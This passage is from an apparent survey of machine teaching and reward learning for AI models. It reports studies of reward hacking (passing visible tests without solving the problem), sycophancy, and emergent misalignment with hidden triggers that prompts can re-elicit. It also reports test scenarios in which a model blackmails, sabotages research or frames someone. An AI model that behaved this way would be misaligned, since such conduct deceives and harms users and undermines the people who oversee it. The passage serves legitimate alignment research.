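With demonstrations, HSCOT did better than uniform teaching while using fewer environments. It used an average of 4.3 of the ordinary grids and 5.5 of the lava grids, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 for uniform teaching. But uniform teaching picks both its environments and its feedback blindly, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of choosing good environments from the benefit of choosing good feedback.

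Emergency stops were the weakest kind of feedback. In one set of 50 lava grids, HSCOT left an average regret of 0.188 when it used only emergency stops, but no regret when it used any one of the other three kinds alone. A stop shows only that halting was better than continuing along one path, so it gives no information about features that are absent from that path.

### Demonstrations or comparisons

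With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the reward more than the other kinds of feedback do. A demonstration shows only that the best behavior beats the alternatives, while comparisons can also show which of two bad alternatives is better.

With little feedback, demonstrations are more efficient than comparisons. A demonstration shows that the chosen action was at least as good as every alternative at every step, whereas a comparison adds only one constraint. Larian and colleagues measured how much of the range of possible weights remained after 1 to 20 random pieces of feedback in one small grid. Demonstrations left the smallest share of that range at every point, and comparisons came close only after about 15 pieces.

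This counts pieces of feedback, not the effort each one takes. A demonstration may take minutes to record and a comparison only seconds to judge, so comparisons might still take less time overall. The ranking also depends on how people pick the feedback. In the lava grids, emergency stops did better than comparisons under uniform teaching. This was because stops tended to happen just before the agent entered the lava, while two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in whether they touched it.

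### Mistakes in the goal or the demonstrations

SCOT and HSCOT both require the true reward, which nobody has for a general-purpose assistant. To use the table of rivals, developers only need to know the right answer in each situation they might record. But if they are wrong about the goal, carefully selected demonstrations will teach the wrong goal efficiently. Zhu and colleagues point out that an attacker who poisons a training set solves the same mathematical problem with a different target.

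Brown and Niekum's guarantees also assume that the demonstrations contain no errors, and a minimal set has no spare demonstrations to offset one. Suppose the developers teach with only the email and the font change, and someone mislabels the email as "go ahead". A learner that discards every contradicted rule will discard the intended one and keep two wrong ones, "only before deletions" and "when money is involved". Developers who expect mistakes could require several different demonstrations against each rival. Removing redundant constraints would then shrink the set less, but a single wrong label would be less likely to determine what the assistant learns.

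### Features that the learner doesn't see

The calculation with $w_u$ and $w_b$ assumed that the assistant can tell which actions are hard to undo. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) studied what happens when the learner can't see the features that matter to the teacher.

In their example, an agent moves along a row of five cells worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can see only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The best behavior is to go to the right-hand end and move back and forth between the last two cells. This looks the same to the learner as the worst behavior, which is to go to the left-hand end and move back and forth between the first two. A teacher can limit the loss by demonstrating a less rewarding behavior, such as moving back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right.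 If the learner mistakes that for its mirror image, it loses much less.

Haug and colleagues measure this danger with a quantity they call *teaching risk*. Let the matrix $A$ turn the true features into what the learner sees, and scale the true weights $\mathbf{w}^*$ so that they have length 1. The teaching risk is

$$\rho=\max_{A v=0,\ \|v\|\le 1}\ \mathbf{w}^*\cdot v.$$

Each $v$ is a feature change the learner can't detect, so $\rho$ is the most that such a change of a given size can alter the reward. It is 0 if the learner sees everything that affects the reward. In the row of cells it is 1, the highest possible value, because the only cell the learner can recognize has no effect on the reward.

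If the risk is high, better demonstrations of the same kind can't guarantee good behavior. The researchers propose teaching the learner about the missing features. For an assistant, this might mean first training it to predict whether an action can be reversed, then training it when to ask. Current language models have probably learned that a sent email is hard to take back, but they may not use that knowledge, just as GPT-4o made little use of its knowledge in the number game.

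### Learners that don't learn as expected

Even a learner that sees the right features may draw a different conclusion from the one the teacher planned. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a learner estimating the slope of a line through the origin. If the slope is 2, the single example $x=1$, $y=2$ is enough for ordinary least squares, which fits the point exactly. Ridge regression shrinks its estimates toward zero, and with a penalty of 1 it estimates a slope of 1 from the same example. A teacher who knows this can show the learner the false example $x=1$, $y=4$ so that it arrives at 2. But if the learner actually uses ordinary least squares, that example teaches it a slope of 4.

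*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) analyzes which of a teacher's misunderstandings do the most harm. The learner gives each hypothesis a starting score and multiplies it by $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate, whenever an example contradicts the hypothesis. If $\eta$ is 1, a single contradiction eliminates a hypothesis.

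Errors in the teacher's estimates of the starting scores do limited damage. If the estimates are off by at most 20%, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times the teacher's target. Errors about the learning rate can make teaching fail completely, leaving the learner wrong at least half the time in the worst cases.

For example, suppose the intended rule and its four rivals start with equal scores, and the developers use the assistant's two-demonstration set of one email and one document. If $\eta$ is 1, these demonstrations leave only the intended rule. If $\eta$ is 0.2, they raise its share of the total score from 20% to only 24%, and the developers would need 17 copies of each to get it above 90%. Developers can use set cover to choose which situations to include, but the number of examples they need of each depends on how the system trains.

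Devidze and colleagues found that stopping too early was the main cause of failure in practice, and they suggest measuring the learner's progress instead of predicting it. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) go further and choose each demonstration after looking at what the learner currently does. In a driving simulator, a teacher with only a rough estimate of the learner's behavior did nearly as well as one that knew exactly how the learner worked. For a language model, this would mean testing it between rounds of training and choosing the next demonstrations to correct its remaining mistakes.

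A teacher's picture of the learner can also go out of date. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, simulated teachers who showed a learner pairs of behaviors and said which was better. When the teacher knew exactly what the learner believed, teaching took about half as many rounds as when the learner chose its own pairs. Part of this advantage disappeared when four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, because they spent time on things the learner already knew. The learner could recover some of the lost advantage by telling each teacher what that teacher was most likely to have wrong about the learner's beliefs. A similar problem could arise when several teams at a company add data to the same model.

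Some learners also have aims of their own. *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) gives the example of a robot that teaches a vegetarian to cook by demonstrating roast chicken. Similarly, if earlier training has made a model very reluctant to interrupt people, it might learn little from demonstrations chosen without regard to this reluctance.

### Do people give informative demonstrations?

Most demonstrations come from people rather than from algorithms. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) compared people who were teaching a task with people who were just doing it. In the first experiment, 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. On average, those who had to show a partner which goal was the right one took a path that didn't also lead toward another goal in 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach the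 goal.

The second experiment, with another 60 people, used colored tiles that were either safe or took away points. People who were teaching walked over more kinds of safe tile and sometimes went in circles on them, which someone who only wanted to finish would have no reason to do. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. A standard learning algorithm that did not account for teaching recovered the true reward more accurately from the teachers' demonstrations than from the others'.

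So people can choose informative demonstrations without training in machine teaching. But these people knew which tiles were safe, had only three colors to explain, and earned a bonus if their partner did well. Someone who is paid for each recording of ordinary computer work has less reason to choose demonstrations carefully, and may not know which rival goals to rule out.

### When the learner misreads the teacher

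A learner that assumes its demonstrations were chosen to teach it can, in principle, learn faster. Brown and Niekum built one that looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are both correct and well chosen. It learned a simulated ball-sorting task from fewer demonstrations than a standard learner did, but SCOT had picked those demonstrations, so the learner's assumption was true in this test.

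Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the learner is wrong about whether a person is teaching. Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. If the person was teaching, this is strong evidence that grass is forbidden, because if grass were allowed, a teacher would have walked on it to show that. If the person was just going somewhere, it is only weak evidence.

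Call a robot literal if it assumes that people are just doing the task. Milli and Dragan prove that the four possible pairings of person and robot always rank in the same order, apart from ties. From best to worst, they are:

1. A person who teaches, with a robot that expects teaching
2. A person who teaches, with a literal robot
3. A person who just does the task, with a literal robot
4. A person who just does the task, with a robot that expects teaching

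The first pairing does at least as well as the second, and the third at least as well as the fourth, because the robots in the first and third are paired with the people they are best matched to. The second does at least as well as the third because its person adapts to the literal robot and the third's doesn't. A robot that reads too much into an ordinary demonstration therefore never does better, and usually does worse, than a robot that reads too little into a helpful demonstration.

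They then tested both robots on the colored-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot was at least as accurate as the robot that expected teaching, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The researchers' model of a teacher fit better than their model of someone doing the task for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the robot that expected teaching was still more accurate in those simulations, so real people must depart from the model in other ways too.

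All of these experiments used small grids or simple simulations, so they don't show how much a language model infers about the intentions behind its training data. It is safer for developers to choose demonstrations as carefully as a teacher would, without relying on the model to infer what they intended. The email and the font change meet this standard because together they directly contradict all four rival goals in the table.

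## How should preference comparisons be chosen to mark where a goal stops?

Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, describes a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from drawings of toy blocks. Winston showed the program arches and *near misses*, structures that fail to be an arch in only one respect. In one near miss, two upright blocks supported a third, as in an arch, but the uprights touched. Because that was the only flaw, the program could infer that the uprights of an arch must stand apart. If the top block had also been missing, the program couldn't have determined which difference mattered.

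Real arches alone could not have shown that the uprights must not touch, because "two uprights with a block on top, touching or not" fits all of them. Similarly, demonstrations of the assistant asking at the right moments don't rule out "ask before everything". A preference comparison includes a rejected response, so it can show where a goal stops as well as where it applies.

*Concept Learning*, a later analysis, interprets Winston's program as an attempt at a focusing strategy, in which a learner works out which features of an example matter. A learner that follows this strategy properly reaches the same concept regardless of the order of the examples. It also never has to retract a conclusion if it sees all the positive examples first. Neural networks have neither guarantee, and they also have trouble with examples that differ in several ways at once.

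### How a reward model divides the credit

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952. The reward model gives each response a score $r$, and the probability that people prefer response $A$ to response $B$ depends only on the gap between the scores:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

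Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual judgments as probable as possible.

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of how helpful an answer is and how long it is, $r=w_h h+w_\ell \ell$. In every pair, the better answer is one unit more helpful and one unit longer, and people choose it 90% of the time. The formula becomes $P=\sigma(w_h+w_\ell)$, so we can infer only that the two weights add up to about 2.2. A reward for helpfulness alone (2.2 and 0) and a reward for length alone (0 and 2.2) both fit perfectly. More pairs of this kind would give a more precise estimate of the sum, but no number of them would show how it divides between the two weights.

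Pairs of answers that differ in only one feature determine each feature's weight. If people choose the more helpful of two equally long answers 90% of the time, $w_h$ must be 2.2, which leaves no weight for length. Similarly, $w_\ell$ must be 0 if people choose the longer of two equally helpful answers half the time.

Without such pairs, the split between the helpfulness and length weights depends on the training method. Developers often add *regularization*, a penalty that keeps weights small. A common version, the ridge penalty, is proportional to $w_h^2+w_\ell^2$. Among weights that add up to 2.2, this penalty is smallest when both are 1.1, so length gets half the credit even though nobody cared about it. The reward model would then predict that, 75% of the time, people prefer an answer that is one unit less helpful but two units longer.

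The split is even only because the two features varied equally. If the better answers are $a$ units more helpful and $b$ units longer, the penalty leads to weights in the ratio $a:b$, and length accounts for $b^2/(a^2+b^2)$ of the gap in scores. When length varies twice as much as helpfulness, its share is 80%. Gradient descent starting from zero gives the same split even without a penalty, as in the toy calculation about deletions.

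### Accurate reward models that teach the wrong thing

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran an early systematic test with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models for three tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. A program judged the comparisons using a known true reward, so the judgments contained no mistakes. The researchers then trained one robot on each learned reward and another on the true one.

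| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success, learned reward | Robot's success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards gave the failing robots higher scores than the successful ones, so the problem was the rewards rather than the robots' training. The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast because speed and reward happened to be slightly correlated in the data.

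The feeding robot is the more useful case for questions of scope. It moved the spoon toward the person's mouth and then past it, behind the head. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approached from the front, where moving it further back always brought it closer to the mouth. The comparisons included no attempts in which the spoon went slightly too far. Removing irrelevant inputs helped the reaching arm a great deal but not the feeding robot, because the spoon's position is relevant and the reward model's error was to keep rewarding backward movement past the mouth.

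*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls failures like the robots' "reward confusion." Reward confusion differs from the CoinRun failure, in which the reward was correct but the agent still learned the wrong goal. An assistant could have both problems if its reward model is wrong and it then misgeneralizes from that model's scores.

In the worked example, length and helpfulness always went together. If they only usually did, enough data would separate their effects, provided that people's judgments followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and the reward model could measure helpfulness without error. But a real reward model measures helpfulness imperfectly, and length then helps it predict what it missed. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this with a reward model given only a noisy measure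 of an answer's content. Ordinary regression gave length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect was zero.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove a broader result for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When an irrelevant feature is more common in the preferred responses, or correlated with the relevant features, the trained model generally gives it some weight even with unlimited data. The proof relies on an approximation that holds only when training changes the model's preferences slightly, but they saw the same pattern in a small neural network outside that range. When they reversed the correlations in the test data, the network was correct about 25% of the time, whether it was trained on 2,000 comparisons or 128,000.

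More recent reward models still tend to score longer answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.37 for three reward models with about 8 billion parameters. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers are sometimes better. A correction meant to reduce the correlation instead raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for one of the models on a new set of responses.

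### Building pairs that isolate one feature

Developers rarely find near misses in ordinary data, so researchers have started to create them. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model list the qualities that should matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy. The model then rewrote existing answers to make them better or worse in one of those qualities while changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite and its original formed a new comparison.

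They also added ties, pairs in which neither response should win. They made each tie by taking two answers to the same question and attaching them to an unrelated one. Both answers were now useless, so any remaining differences between them, such as length or formatting, should not affect the score. They kept only the new pairs for which an ordinary reward model's prediction was wrong or had low confidence.

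With Gemma-2-9B as the base, the ordinary reward model picked the better response 81.2% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, and the model trained with the new pairs picked it 87.8% of the time. Most of the improvement came from questions about safety and reasoning. Results on difficult chat questions were mixed, and in some versions an earlier, simpler method of adding data did better. Versions of the training set with ties did better than the version without them, so the reward model seems to have needed to learn what to ignore as well as what to reward.

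When Srivastava and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of several answers, the system gave fewer harmful answers and refused harmless requests about as often as before. They attribute this to contrasting pairs that mark the boundary of harmful content more accurately.

Ties can work without any rewriting. Moya and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to recommend one of two hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined the right choice, but irrelevant details such as lobby size and number of employees almost always favored the same hotel. The researchers then added ties, which were pairs of about equally good hotels with the winner picked at random. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a plainer account of the same work, reports the model's accuracy when the irrelevant details were still correlated with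 quality, were uncorrelated with it, or had the correlation reversed.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, hotels alike in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, hotels very different in those details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the extra benefit in the last row must come from the contrast between the hotels. The model did somewhat better when the correlation held, so it was probably still using the details to some extent.

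A random winner teaches the model to be indifferent because of the shape of the loss. If $m$ is the gap between the two scores, the average loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is smallest at $m=0$. A model that prefers big lobbies loses more when the small lobby wins than it gains when the big one does, so its preference shrinks. The size of the push depends on $m$, and a tie about which the model is already indifferent has no effect.

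This suggests an easy way to choose ties, which *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) tested on a similar hotel task. The researchers trained a model on ordinary comparisons, measured how strongly it preferred one side of each candidate tie, and retrained with the ties where that preference was strongest. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy under reversed correlations was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. The method needs a pool of pairs whose two sides are equally good, and the researchers leave open how to build one outside artificial tasks like this.

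### Which comparisons the assistant needs

In each comparison, people choose between the assistant asking first and going ahead in the same situation. As before, asking is worth $w_u$ if the action is hard to undo, plus $w_b$ if a warning box appears, minus a penalty $c$ for interrupting. When both conditions hold, people prefer asking with probability $\sigma(w_u+w_b-c)$ under the Bradley–Terry formula.

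Suppose that people agree 95% of the time about which response is better in each situation, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.9, and that a light ridge penalty determines whatever the comparisons do not. The table shows the reward model's predicted rate at which people prefer asking. People actually prefer asking in the first two situations but not in the last two.

| Situations in the comparisons | Delete a file; box | Send an email; no box | Change a font; box | Open a document; no box |
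|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion only | 95% | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| Deletion and email | 95% | 95% | 81% | 81% |
| Deletion and document | 95% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Deletion, email and document | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% |

When the comparisons cover only deletions, the penalty splits the credit equally among irreversibility, the box and asking itself. The cost $c$ comes out negative, so the reward model rewards questions for their own sake and favors asking before opening a document. Adding the email, another case where asking is right, removes the credit for the box but broadens the goal, raising the general preference for asking from 73% to 81%. Only the comparison in which people reject a needless question makes $c$ positive. These figures depend on the weights starting at zero, whereas a real model starts with existing tendencies.

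The comparisons that mark the lower edge of the goal's scope are those in which the assistant fails to ask and people mark that as worse. The upper edge needs comparisons in which the assistant asks needlessly and people prefer the version that simply went ahead. To locate either edge closely, developers can use twin situations that differ in one respect and have opposite answers, such as:

- deleting a file for good, or moving it to the recycle bin
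- sending an email, or saving it as a draft
- placing an order, or adding the item to a shopping cart
- force-pushing to a shared branch of a project, or to a private copy

These comparisons are near misses in Winston's sense. A model should also learn more from them than the agent did from the mazes with cheese near the corner, because the loss on a comparison depends on which response people chose, not on how much was at stake. If people reliably reject a response that asks before saving a draft, that comparison trains the model as strongly as one about a lost payment.

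The reward gap learned from a comparison depends on how often people agree, so it may not reflect how serious a mistake is. People may agree equally often that the assistant should ask before wiping a disk and that it shouldn't ask before opening a document. Both comparisons then get a gap of 2.9, even if wiping a disk without asking is a thousand times worse than asking needlessly. If the assistant isn't sure whether a command can be undone, equal gaps give it the most expected reward for asking only when it thinks the command is more likely than not to be irreversible. Given the actual difference in harm, it should ask even when that probability is 0.1%. Developers could correct this by including comparisons in which a command's effect is unclear and people prefer that the assistant ask.

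Ties are useful mainly for cues that are part of the response. For example, two equally good questions, one brief and one long and apologetic, make a natural tie. The warning box is part of the situation and is there whichever response the assistant gives, so developers have to repeat the same choice with and without the box.

Larian and colleagues found comparisons less efficient than demonstrations when feedback is scarce. When the choice is simply between asking and going ahead, a demonstration of going ahead gives the same information as a comparison. Comparisons become more valuable when both responses are imperfect. For example, people can mark one well-timed question as better than five separate ones without anyone having to demonstrate the ideal behavior.

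### When people disagree about the edge

Judgments get less reliable near the boundary. If people agree 95% of the time, about five judgments are usually enough to tell which response is better. If they split 60 to 40, it takes about 100 judgments to distinguish that reliably from an even split. Examples close to the boundary therefore need many more judgments each, so developers may do better with pairs that are similar in form but have a clear answer, like the email and the draft.

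Some disagreement reflects real differences in preference rather than error. If half of users wanted the assistant to ask before changing a shared calendar and half found that annoying, the Bradley–Terry model would give asking and not asking the same score, as if everyone were indifferent. More judgments would not help unless the data also recorded something about the users that predicts which response they prefer.

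Irrelevant cues also sway people most when the choice is close. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* warns that judges who have to pick a winner between nearly equal responses may favor whichever looks better, and that training on those judgments can strengthen the cue developers wanted to weaken. Recording such a pair as a tie avoids this. Noisy judgments can also do harm. When Tien and colleagues made their simulated judges less reliable, the reward models still did well on test comparisons, but the robots trained on them did much worse.

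### New cues in artificial pairs

Developers could make comparisons for the lower edge by taking recordings in which the assistant asked a question and cutting the question out. The rejected version is then always shorter, so a reward for length fits these pairs as well as a reward for asking. Making pairs for the upper edge by inserting needless questions reverses the pattern, because the longer version loses. But if a language model wrote only the inserted questions, its style would mark the bad ones, so the same model should also write the good questions. Srivastava and colleagues' method has some of this balance, because a rewritten answer wins when it is better than the original and loses when it is worse.

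They acknowledge that it is hard to change one quality alone. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and a paraphrase meant to change only the style can alter the content. They partly compensate by also pairing the rewritten answers with unrelated questions and labeling those pairs as ties, so that the longer answer is not preferred there. *DynaCF* (2026) makes its pairs with fixed rules, such as simple substitutions, instead of free rewriting. This should leave fewer stylistic traces, but it can change only what someone has written a rule for. For robots, *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) describes training a reward model on pairs made from recordings that are rewound, reversed or taken from another task, so no behavior has to be invented.

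Adding and removing a feature can reveal whether a reward model has learned to respond to it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a suspected feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and counts the evidence as strong only if both scores change as expected. Developers could test the warning box the same way, by adding it to a recording of a harmless action and deleting it from a recording of a dangerous one.

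Successfully correcting one bias may introduce another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with reinforcement learning and a penalty for long answers. The answers got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. They also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it to another feature.

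They also prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can tell the two apart, because training leads the model to produce responses unlike those in the set. High accuracy on held-out comparisons about warning boxes would therefore not be enough. Developers would have to train the assistant on the new reward, then check how often it asks when a box appears and whether it has begun to respond to something else, such as the word "delete".

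## Does stating the reason fix scope better than adding examples?

Developers can tell the model what the examples are meant to teach instead of choosing better examples. A note attached to the deletion demonstrations could explain that the assistant asks first because deletions are hard to undo. That reason would also cover sending emails and making purchases, even if no demonstration included them. Experiments show that such explanations can change how widely a model generalizes, sometimes a great deal. But explanations also leave some cases unclear, and nobody appears to have compared them with well-chosen examples that take equal effort to produce.

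### Accounting for an unwanted trait

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models with an instruction that asks for a trait the developers don't want, then removed the instruction after training. In their simplest test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals for unrelated questions too. When the same examples came with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the prompt mentioned capitals instead, the model still answered in Spanish but almost never in capitals.

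The two traits always appeared together in the examples, so the examples couldn't show which one the developers wanted. The instruction separated the traits by giving the model another explanation for one of them.

The same method works against emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to bad behavior more broadly. Tan and colleagues used three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unusual tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misaligned answers for all three. The models still showed the narrow behavior when tested without the instruction. For insecure code, an instruction that described subtle coding errors also worked, but a similar one that didn't mention the errors did not.

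In another test, the instruction had to describe the scope of the behavior as well as its content to work well. The researchers mixed 6,000 insecure programs, whose prompts all contained a strange marker, with 6,000 secure programs, whose prompts did not. The model learned to misbehave when the prompt contained the marker. Telling it during training that the assistant was evil did little to prevent this. Telling it that the assistant behaved unusually only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" worked much better, even though the instruction didn't identify the marker.

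### Which instructions work

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four other kinds of data in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They compared how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the unwanted habit before training with how well it prevented the habit afterwards.

| What the data taught | Unwanted habit | Model | Correlation |
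|---|---|---|---|
| Solving coding problems | Passing the visible test without solving the problem | Mixtral | 0.57 |
| Checking a user's math | Agreeing with wrong answers | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Writing persuasive replies | Insulting people | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Giving higher ratings when a review mentions ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |

In the math data, the user was right in every training example, so "agree with the user" fit the examples as well as "agree if the answer is correct". Telling the model during training that the user's answer was correct made it less likely to endorse wrong answers later. But the effect depended on the wording in ways that would be hard to predict. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

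The restaurant reviews resemble the warning-box problem. Every training review that mentioned ambiance was rated 3 or 4, and every other review was rated 0 to 2. Wichers and colleagues reversed this correlation in the test. Instructing the model during training to rate ambiance reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Training on reviews without the correlation still worked somewhat better, but adding one sentence takes much less work than building a new dataset.

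Some traits are hard to bring out with any instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found this in several of its tests, including ones on emergent misalignment, where the original model may have refused to comply. It reports that the best of ten rewordings told the model to "play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor".

### Why it works, and why it suits some problems better than others

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general. They tested this by first teaching a small model that Bob speaks Spanish. Afterwards, "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction at keeping the model from speaking Spanish in general. The effect was weaker in a parallel test where the model learned that Alice writes in capitals.

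The toy calculation from the discussion of narrow training can illustrate the idea. There, training on deletions adjusted a general tendency to check with the user, $g$, and a tendency specific to deletions, $c$. Now suppose the training prompts also say "Check with the user about everything", and that this instruction alone supplies a fraction $p$ of the inclination to ask that the demonstrations require. Training can also strengthen the assistant's response to the instruction by an amount $d$. Setting the required inclination to 1 gives

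$$p+kg+c+d=1.$$

Gradient descent divides the missing $1-p$ among the three adjustable parts in the ratio $k^2:1:1$. Once the developers remove the instruction, the inclination to ask about things other than deletions is

$$f_{\text{elsewhere}}=\frac{k^2}{k^2+2}\,(1-p).$$

With $k=3$, this is 0.82 if the instruction has no effect of its own and 0.16 if it supplies 80% of the inclination. That fits the finding that instructions work better when they bring out the trait more strongly.

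The assistant no longer asks about everything, but its inclination to ask before deletions also falls, to 0.18. Inoculation can separate Spanish from capitals because they are different traits. "Ask before everything" and "ask if hard to undo" lead to the same action in every deletion demonstration, so an instruction that accounts for one also accounts for the other. Developers could more safely use inoculation against a habit that merely accompanies the questions, such as apologizing at length each time.

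The calculation also predicts a side effect. If someone puts the instruction back, the assistant's inclination to ask about other things jumps to 0.98, because it has learned to ask when it sees the instruction.

### When the instruction becomes a trigger

*Conditional misalignment* found this side effect in real models when it tested inoculation on three datasets. The original instruction could bring the misbehavior back, as could harmless prompts of a similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, but it didn't disappear.

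The same paper weakens an earlier result, in which GPT-4o seemed to stay well behaved after training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. GPT-4.1, trained on the same data, was broadly misaligned when the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose.

Mixing in ordinary examples can hide misbehavior in the same way. In another of the paper's experiments, 20% of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

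Later work suggests that the instruction doesn't affect the model quite as a reason would affect a person. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark unsafe training material. Negating the instruction or replacing the word with English synonyms often still produced misbehavior, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt restored the behavior more strongly when it put the model in an internal state closer to the one the training instruction had produced. This similarity in internal state predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording did.

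One proposed repair, from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), uses more examples. It puts the inoculation instruction back and trains the model to respond as it would without that instruction. These examples distinguish the intended behavior from the rule "misbehave when this instruction appears".

### From a single principle to reasons

Developers can also explain the behavior they want. In Constitutional AI, an early version of this from Anthropic, a model judges responses against written principles in place of human judges. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, replaced a list of principles with a single one, roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest models generalized from it and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in things like power. More detailed principles still gave finer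 control over particular harms.

A principle as broad as "good for humanity" leaves a lot to interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts that Kundu and colleagues recognized the model would interpret it based on its earlier training, possibly with biases that would be hard to spot before release. The principle also influenced the trained model only indirectly, through judgments about particular responses.

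*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations with and without explicit ethical reasoning. The tests put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table gives the share of cases in which it did one of these things after further training. Dataset sizes are in tokens, the pieces of words that language models process.

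| Added training data | Size | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The assistant behaves well in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The assistant advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The assistant declined to do anything wrong in every example in the second and third rows, but what it wrote while declining differed. To produce the better responses, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions about honesty, openness, leaving important decisions to people and similar matters, then removed those instructions before training. The results were similar when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the number of examples doesn't explain the improvement.

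It is less clear that the reasons themselves fix the scope. The extra instructions may also have made the responses more careful or given them a more consistent character. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice dataset with access to the relevant part of Anthropic's guidelines, and skipping this step raised the misalignment rate to 19%. But the rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the explanations.

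The advice data matched the result from the largest set of situations similar to the tests, using one twenty-eighth as many tokens. This doesn't show whether reasons work better than examples, because both datasets contained reasoning. It does suggest that a small dataset can teach a principle well even when its situations look quite unlike the tests. In the advice data the user faced the dilemma, while in the tests the assistant did. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests, whereas training on situations like the original tests mostly improved results on those tests.

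Inoculation seems to work in reverse here too. Kutasov and colleagues report that placing an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses reduced misalignment more. In the toy calculation, such an instruction makes $p$ negative, so training has to build a stronger general tendency to overcome it.

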